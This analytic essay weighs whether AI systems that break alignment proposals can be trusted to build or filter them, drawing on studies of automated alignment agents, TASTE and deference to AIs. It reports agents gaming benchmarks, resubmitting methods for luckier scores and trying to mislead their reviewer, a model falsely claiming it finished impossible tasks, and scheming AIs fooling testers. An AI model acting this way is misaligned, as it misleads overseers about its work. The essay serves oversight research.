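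This is a repair loop that uses a fixed set of benchmarks to break proposed methods, so it misses the forms of each failure that the benchmarks do not test for. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the resulting method did not generalise. With the full set, the best method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost every failure in conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke it.

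The comparison with people was not entirely even. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours each, but they could not test their ideas and revise them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

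For each failure, the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while people had supplied about four ideas. Even if an agent's attempt were no better on average than a person's idea, and all the scores were independent draws from the same distribution, an agent would have the top score on any one failure about 97 percent of the time, and on all seven about 82 percent of the time. The comparison therefore shows that agents who can make many attempts find good methods, but not that their individual ideas are better than people's. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

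They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents in both groups had read the same published research, so the result doesn't mean that they could do without human work.

The agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 runs and excluded 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans (some runs involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it was working on, and none became a reported method. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases. The agents ran on the same model, so it may have missed kinds of cheating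 that both would overlook. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The study also appeared on Anthropic's blog under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title fits the evidence better. All ten failures are well known and measurable, and the results may not carry over to research where success is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues give eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's contest, as an example. They also did not test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks.

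These results are only about skill at building. Chen and colleagues did not ask the agents to find counterexamples to anyone else's proposal, so the study has no measure of their skill at breaking proposals to compare with their success at building them.

### When errors look like good research

Bowkis and colleagues focus on research that benchmarks cannot settle. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next one is safe. Each round produces an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aim. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent doing the research is honest.

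Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests, and someone must judge how much a good result means. Chen and colleagues could tell from benchmarks which method scored best, but not whether a better score would mean safer behaviour in real use.

AI agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers are not used to looking for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

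The most serious problem may be that the errors are correlated. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that an agent is not scheming, and each has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if they all rely on one theory of how such agents behave, and all are wrong if that theory is false, then a 5 percent chance that the theory is false means at least a 5 percent chance that all ten are wrong. More papers based on the same theory would not lower that minimum.

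When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods took the same basic approach of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Using an LLM judge could push the agents towards more novel methods, but in one of the two cases tested, the novel method did worse in the audits. The ideas of ARC's human entrants also converged, so this problem is not limited to AI systems.

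It is less clear how far Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies to breaking. They note that even attacking a model involves judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model does. ARC acknowledged that it made many judgement calls in its contest and that its standards differed slightly between the first and second halves. A breaker rewarded for persuading reviewers could learn to write convincing but wrong objections, just as a builder could learn to write persuasive proposals.

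Still, a reader can check a specific counterexample without trusting whoever found it, as the entrant in ARC's comments did. A valid counterexample defeats the proposal even if the breaker has many blind spots, or if a hundred copies of the breaker share them. Most of what Bowkis and colleagues fear therefore does not affect a counterexample that someone has checked.

The argument applies almost as strongly to a breaker's report that it found nothing as it does to a builder's proposals, because a reviewer may have no way to see what the breaker missed. Ten such reports from copies of one model have the same weakness as the ten papers.

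### How alignment differs from the other fields

Cryptographers, mathematicians and programmers mostly agree on what counts as a break. Bernstein could apply one rule to all 69 schemes, and a programmer can test a suspected break by running the program on the input. ARC, however, warned its entrants that its rules were not fully precise. Even with precise rules, researchers would have to choose between the worst-case game and the probabilistic one, and the same breaker could score very differently in the two.

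Alignment also has few proposals known to be sound, apart from ones that give up too much to be useful. So nobody can measure a breaker's false-alarm rate the way a mathematician could, by mixing true theorems with false conjectures and counting how often someone rejects the true ones. ARC's 197 entries would not help much, because ARC did not identify any of them as sound. A breaker who answered every entry with some version of the human simulator would often be right, but we could not tell whether they would also reject a proposal that worked.

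Feedback from use is slower or missing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, and abandoned the idea only after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a similar mistake if they discover it only after a dangerous AI is in use. They do get quick feedback on failures like sycophancy and jailbreaks, which is one reason benchmarks for those exist.

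Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, which takes only successful examples. Alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even when people or circumstances push it to, and nobody can responsibly test a very powerful AI until it causes a disaster.

Researchers could make up for some of the missing feedback by checking one another's work. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is very small, and Navaie classified the papers alone. If the sample were random, as many as 28 percent of such papers could still cite an independent check (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval).

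None of these studies scored the same AI systems on both breaking and building alignment proposals. Chen and colleagues measured building, while Cooper and colleagues' index, described earlier, mainly measures how well models judge arguments. Even if the same models took both tests, their scores would come from different kinds of problems, and neither test requires a model to write a counterexample to an alignment proposal and then design a better one.

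## What a high breaker score justifies, and what it does not

An AI company may have a system that is very good at breaking alignment proposals before anyone has measured whether it can build them. The company will then have to decide what to trust the system with. A high breaker score is not enough on its own to justify giving it even the modest job of sorting other people's proposals.

### What survival is worth

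Suppose 5 percent of 2,000 proposals are sound, and a breaker catches 90 percent of the flawed ones but wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them for alignment proposals.

Ninety of the 100 sound proposals survive, as do 190 of the 1,900 flawed ones. A surviving proposal therefore has a 32 percent chance (90/280) of being sound, even though the breaker score is 90 percent.

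The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a proposal is sound divided by the chance that it is flawed:

odds after = odds before × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the breaker score and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Here the fraction is 0.9/0.1, so surviving multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19. That is strong evidence, but the proposals started from a long way down.

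| Sound at the start | What the proposals survived | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | One breaker | 32% |
| 1% | One breaker | 8% |
| 5% | Two breakers with independent errors | 81% |
| 5% | Two breakers, the second catching half of the flaws the first missed | 46% |
| 5% | Two breakers with identical judgements | 32% |

If two breakers make independent errors, the second still catches 90 percent of the flawed proposals that the first missed. Two copies of one model are unlikely to come close to that because, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, they share weights and training.

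The calculation is very sensitive to the share of flaws the breaker misses. If the 90 percent catch rate came from a test set of 100 flawed proposals, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 82 to 95 percent. That uncertainty alone puts the chance that a surviving proposal is sound anywhere between 21 and 49 percent. If the new proposals have less familiar flaws than the test set, and the breaker catches only 60 percent of them, the chance drops to 11 percent.

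Counting the survivors doesn't help much, because we would also expect 280 if the breaker caught 86 percent of flawed proposals and none of the 2,000 were sound.

Nobody can judge the filter by its results at the time of selection, either. Bernstein, who found high failure rates among ciphers that had survived early attacks, notes that any process that skips broken designs looks perfect at that point. Its mistakes become visible only when someone finds new attacks.

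### When the builder checks its own drafts

Suppose one AI system writes the 2,000 drafts, attacks them all, and submits only the 280 it can't break. If a reviewer then asks the same system to attack those 280, it will find nothing, because it has already discarded every draft it knows how to break. Its breaker score on these proposals will be zero, whatever it scores on other people's.

The right answer is still 32 percent after this second failure to find a flaw, because the system had already used that evidence in choosing what to submit. The reviewer might easily treat the failure as new evidence, multiply the odds by nine again, and wrongly arrive at 81 percent.

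Even 32 percent is probably too high. A builder that understands a kind of flaw will tend to avoid it while drafting, so its drafts should contain a larger share of flaws it doesn't understand, which is the problem Schneier's law describes. If the system misses 10 percent of the flaws in other people's proposals but half of the flaws in its own, then 90 sound drafts and 950 flawed ones survive, and a submitted proposal has a 9 percent chance of being sound.

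An outside breaker helps much more here. One that catches 90 percent of the remaining flaws, with the same false-alarm rate as before, would raise the 9 percent to 46 percent. The reviewer should also ask to see the discarded drafts. They show what the system can already break, so an outside breaker can concentrate on other flaws.

### Picking the best of many drafts

The number of drafts matters if the breaker scores each one and the builder submits the one with the highest score, but not if the breaker only passes or fails each draft and someone picks a survivor at random.

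Suppose that 5 percent of drafts are sound and one in a thousand has a flaw the breaker can't detect. The breaker gives low marks to all other flawed drafts, so its breaker score is 99.9 percent. It gives good marks to the sound drafts, but even better marks to those with the undetected flaw. This is plausible because a sound design usually has drawbacks that a critic can see, while a design that takes a shortcut the critic can't see may appear to have no drawbacks.

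With *N* drafts, the top-rated one is sound if the batch contains a sound draft and no blind-spot draft. The probability of that is

0.999^*N* − 0.949^*N*

| Number of drafts | Chance that the top-rated draft is sound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

At first, more drafts help, because a batch of ten often contains no sound draft. Beyond about 80, more drafts make the winner less likely to be sound, and by 5,000 the winner almost certainly has the invisible flaw. If the breaker instead gave sound drafts and drafts with the invisible flaw equal marks, and the builder chose among them at random, large batches would do no harm and the winner would be sound about 98 percent of the time. So the danger comes from blind spots that make a flawed design look better than a sound one. Training a builder on the breaker's marks could cause the same problem with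 fewer drafts, because the builder would learn to produce whatever gets high marks.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a way to estimate the damage in advance. Researchers can select designs using a deliberately weak check, then examine the winners with a better one that takes more resources. The drop in measured quality shows how much the weak check missed. Repeating this with stronger and stronger checks might show whether the drop shrinks towards zero. However, the method can't reveal flaws that even the best available check misses.

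Selection of this kind may already have affected one of the tests of AI judgement. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 both to write the safety research proposals in TASTE and to filter them over several rounds of picking the best. The filtering may have removed the differences that such a model notices most easily before any other model saw the proposals. This may partly explain why most models later did so badly at choosing between them, although Baig and colleagues did not test for it.

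### What a high score predicts about building

Suppose researchers have measured many AI systems and found a correlation of 0.7 between breaker scores and builder scores. A system is two standard deviations above average at breaking. Its expected builder score is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average, with a typical error around that prediction of

√(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71

If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the 95 percent range for the system's building score is about 0 to 2.8, centered on 1.4. The system is almost certainly an above-average builder but has only about a 20 percent chance of being as exceptional at building as it is at breaking.

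A system that is better than average at building proposals may still produce mostly flawed ones. If the average system's proposals are sound 5 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across systems, the best guess for this system is about 9 percent. Even at the top of the range, 13 percent, about seven of every eight proposals would be flawed. A company that adopted this system's proposals because of its breaker score would be making a bad mistake, even though the correlation between breaking and building is real and fairly strong.

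The correlation is also uncertain. A value of 0.7 measured on 14 systems, the number in Yang and Wang's mechanics study, has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.90. Several of those systems came from the same companies, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent examples. The prediction also holds only within the range of systems measured so far. A new system that breaks proposals far better than any of them might also build far better, or its extra skill at breaking might come from something that doesn't help with building.

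### Four uses of a breaker

How much this matters depends on how people use the breaker. The least risky use is accepting counterexamples that people can check. In the example with 2,000 proposals, the breaker objects to 1,710 flawed ones and 10 sound ones, so 99.4 percent of its objections are correct. Someone who called every proposal flawed would still be right 95 percent of the time. The breaker is more useful because each of its objections comes with a counterexample that a person can check.

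The check has to cover the reason as well as the verdict. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline and that everything she believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie has this duty.

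One critic objects that the first premise makes a moral claim. Three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated the objection 0.9. A better objection, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise makes a moral claim, since anyone who accepts it must also accept whatever Aunt Dahlia believes about morality. Both objections lead to the conclusion that the argument fails, but a builder who trusted the first one would repair the wrong premise.

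Claude Opus 4 is an old model, and Cooper and colleagues chose this example because it was one of the model's largest mistakes. The example still shows why a second AI system's approval of a counterexample is weaker evidence than a person's check. Having people check is practical for short arguments, which took the experts about 5 to 15 minutes each. At ten minutes each, all 1,720 objections would take one person about seven working weeks. A real alignment proposal would take longer to read.

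Filtering other people's proposals requires more trust in the breaker, because nobody checks the breaker's decisions. It cuts the number of proposals people need to read from 2,000 to 280, but it also throws away 10 of the 100 sound ones, or 19 if two independent breakers must both approve. When sound proposals are this rare, people should probably read a sample of the rejects too.

Existing measures don't always show how many false alarms a filter would raise. Epoch AI describes a model's score on Cooper and colleagues' collection as the correlation between its ratings of arguments and the experts' ratings. A model that rated every argument 0.3 higher than the experts would correlate perfectly with them but accept many bad objections.

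A company can reduce false alarms by training a separate judge to weed out bad objections. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model on expert ratings improved its agreement with experts on new critiques. Most of the gain came from recognising poor critiques. The improvement persisted after the researchers rewrote the critiques, so it didn't depend only on writing style.

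People also need evidence that the breaker actually searched for flaws. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples. A breaker that stopped early and reported finding nothing would let flawed proposals through. It would help to require a record of the cases it tried and to include some proposals with known flaws without telling it.

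Another quick check is whether the breaker's answers are consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone can ask one copy for the probability that a proposal fails and another copy for the probability that it fails in one particular way. The second number can't be higher than the first. Cooper and colleagues use questions like this in their index of conceptual reasoning, and they treat inconsistent answers as a good sign that one shouldn't trust a model on those questions by default.

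Ranking the surviving proposals is harder, because none has obvious flaws and the task is to decide which of several plausible ones deserves time and money. The best evidence comes from TASTE, which tests whether a model can predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60 percent of the time, while most models did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right 77 percent of the time.

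Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on Cooper and colleagues' index in August 2026, at 73.6; they estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. But Baig and colleagues report that it performed near chance on TASTE. Most of the index measures how well a model judges objections to a text, which is fairly close to a breaker's work. So the model that was best at judging objections seems to have been barely able to predict which research proposals the experts would prefer. TASTE scores have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so differences between individual models are weak evidence, but Opus 5 was clearly below the researchers' score of 77 percent.

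The detailed results are more worrying for anyone ranking rival answers to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but, by subtraction, on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their results on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

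TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not the ability to tell which proposal will work. Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the researchers' discussions and traced 23 percent of the disagreements to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, 21 percent to different weightings of importance, novelty and practicality, and 17 percent to one person misreading the proposal. Before relying on an AI's ranking, a company would want evidence that the AI's top-ranked proposals later turned out better than the others, and that swapping the order or hiding the question doesn't change the result.

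Adopting the AI's own proposals without checking their content is deference, which requires evidence that the AI is good at building proposals. The minimum is a builder score from independent attackers. Redwood Research proposes several further tests, including trial projects in alignment itself and in other fields, such as string theory, where experts can better judge the work. The trainers would have to keep the known results out of the AI's training data. Redwood also suggests testing whether the AI can reproduce or improve on unpublished research from organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

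Redwood Research thinks the main difficulty is that checking some work takes about as long as doing it. If an AI does the equivalent of several years of conceptual research, people may need many months or even years to judge it. Redwood Research therefore expects companies to defer to AIs on some tasks well before they defer on everything. This seems right, and it means an AI could earn trust as a breaker while people still did most of the building. Redwood Research also assumes throughout that someone has separately ruled out scheming, because an AI trying to mislead its testers could do well on all of these tests.

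### The case for relying on breakers more

A company short of time might reasonably object that this standard is too strict. Human experts are also poor judges of proposals, and they are slow. The company only needs a breaker that improves on the choice it would otherwise make, not one that proves proposals sound. If the alternative is a proposal with a 5 percent chance of being sound, one with a 32 percent chance is much better.

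It can also add more breakers, perhaps from different companies or using different methods. If 5 percent of proposals are sound to begin with, four breakers with independent errors would raise the chance that a proposal that passes all of them is sound to 99.7 percent, but they would also reject about a third of the sound proposals. Weaker breakers help too if there are enough of them. Five that each catch only 70 percent of flaws, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise the chance to 93 percent.

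Better builders would also help. If 30 percent of proposals were sound, one that survived a single 90 percent breaker would have a 79 percent chance of being sound. Breakers can help builders improve by giving them counterexamples to learn from.

Redwood Research also argues that if nobody can slow AI development, people will eventually have to defer to AI systems they can't fully check. It says the first ones don't have to be perfect, as long as they are good enough to improve their successors. Redwood guesses that, given a good start, these systems would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over other dangers. It puts a question mark after that number, and says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky.

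The argument for adding breakers is the strongest of these, but it depends heavily on the breakers missing flaws independently. Suppose all four share a blind spot covering 1 percent of flaws. Nineteen of the 1,900 flawed proposals will get past all four, while about 66 sound proposals survive. The chance that a survivor is sound is then 77 percent instead of 99.7. Adding more breakers of the same quality would eventually lower that chance, since they would keep rejecting sound proposals but never catch those 19.

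Whether 77 percent is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Adopting a proposal is worthwhile, on average, only if

loss if it is flawed / gain if it is sound < odds that it is sound

With one breaker, the odds are 9:19, so the loss has to be less than about half the gain. With two independent breakers, the loss can be up to 4.3 times the gain. A company that tests a training method on a small model and can discard the result will often meet that condition. If a mistake would do a hundred times as much harm as a success would do good, the company needs odds of at least 100:1, and adding more breakers who share that blind spot cannot raise the odds that high.

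There is a good case for using AI breakers heavily where mistakes are reversible, and for spending money to make them different from one another. The case for using their approval as the last check before an irreversible step is much weaker.

### Designing the missing test

A proper test of transfer would score the same systems on breaking and building, using proposals that the organisers know to be sound or flawed. The hardest part is finding sound ones. They could come from small artificial problems, such as a SmartVault with so few possible situations and reporters that a computer can check them all. For each sound proposal, the organisers could make a flawed version by changing one assumption, as Yang and Wang did with mechanics problems.

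Toy problems may be too easy or too unlike real ones, so the test should also include real research with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that is too recent to be in a model's training data, and work that a specialist can judge reliably but a non-specialist can't. The second kind lets researchers see whether a supervision method helps the non-specialist reach the specialist's answer.

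The organisers should rewrite all the proposals in one style. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote were almost always strong, while AI-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a model could do well on their collection by recognising who wrote what. They also looked for critiques that their best AI judges disagreed on. Choosing proposals the same way would keep the test from filling up with flaws that every system already finds.

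The test needs many sound proposals to measure the false-alarm rate well. If the test had only 20 and a system wrongly rejected two, the system's true rate could be from about 1 to 32 percent. With 140 sound proposals and 14 wrong rejections, the range would be roughly 6 to 16 percent.

Some tasks should measure how well a system repairs a flawed proposal. The organisers would give it the proposal and one counterexample, then test the repaired version against other counterexamples, including close variants of the first. A repair should lose credit if it makes the method useless or too resource-intensive.

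For the building tasks, every system would get the same problems, computing power and limit on the number of drafts. People and AI systems from other developers would then attack the resulting proposals without knowing who had built them, and earn money for each valid counterexample. The organisers could mix in some proposals with known flaws to estimate how many flawed proposals the attackers miss. If the attackers broke 80 percent of those planted proposals and 60 of 100 real ones, we could estimate that about 75 of the real ones were flawed. This would be an underestimate if the planted flaws were easier to find. Attackers should also try again a year later with newer tools.

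To see whether any correlation between the two scores is more than general ability, the researchers could compare systems with similar scores on unrelated tests but different breaker scores. Or they could calculate the correlation that remains after allowing for general ability *G*:

(*r*_BS − *r*_BG × *r*_SG) / √((1 − *r*_BG²)(1 − *r*_SG²))

Here *r*_BS is the correlation between breaking and building, and the other two are the correlations of each with general ability. If *r*_BS is 0.7 and the others are both 0.8, the correlation that remains after controlling for general ability is only about 0.17. A study would need about thirty systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5, and those systems would have to be less closely related than most current models are.

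Testing the effect of training needs fewer systems, because researchers can start from copies of one model. One group of copies would learn to break proposals. A second would learn only to locate flaws, without seeing any corrections, and a third would get the same amount of practice as the first on unrelated reasoning problems. The researchers would then compare all three groups on the building tasks. They would need to repeat the training several times with each model, and then with models from other developers.

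To test whether skill at breaking is enough for building, the organisers should pick systems only for their breaker scores and decide in advance what share of those systems' proposals must survive attack. Without that threshold, they could treat a rise in the survival rate from 5 to 9 percent as evidence that the best breakers are also good builders.
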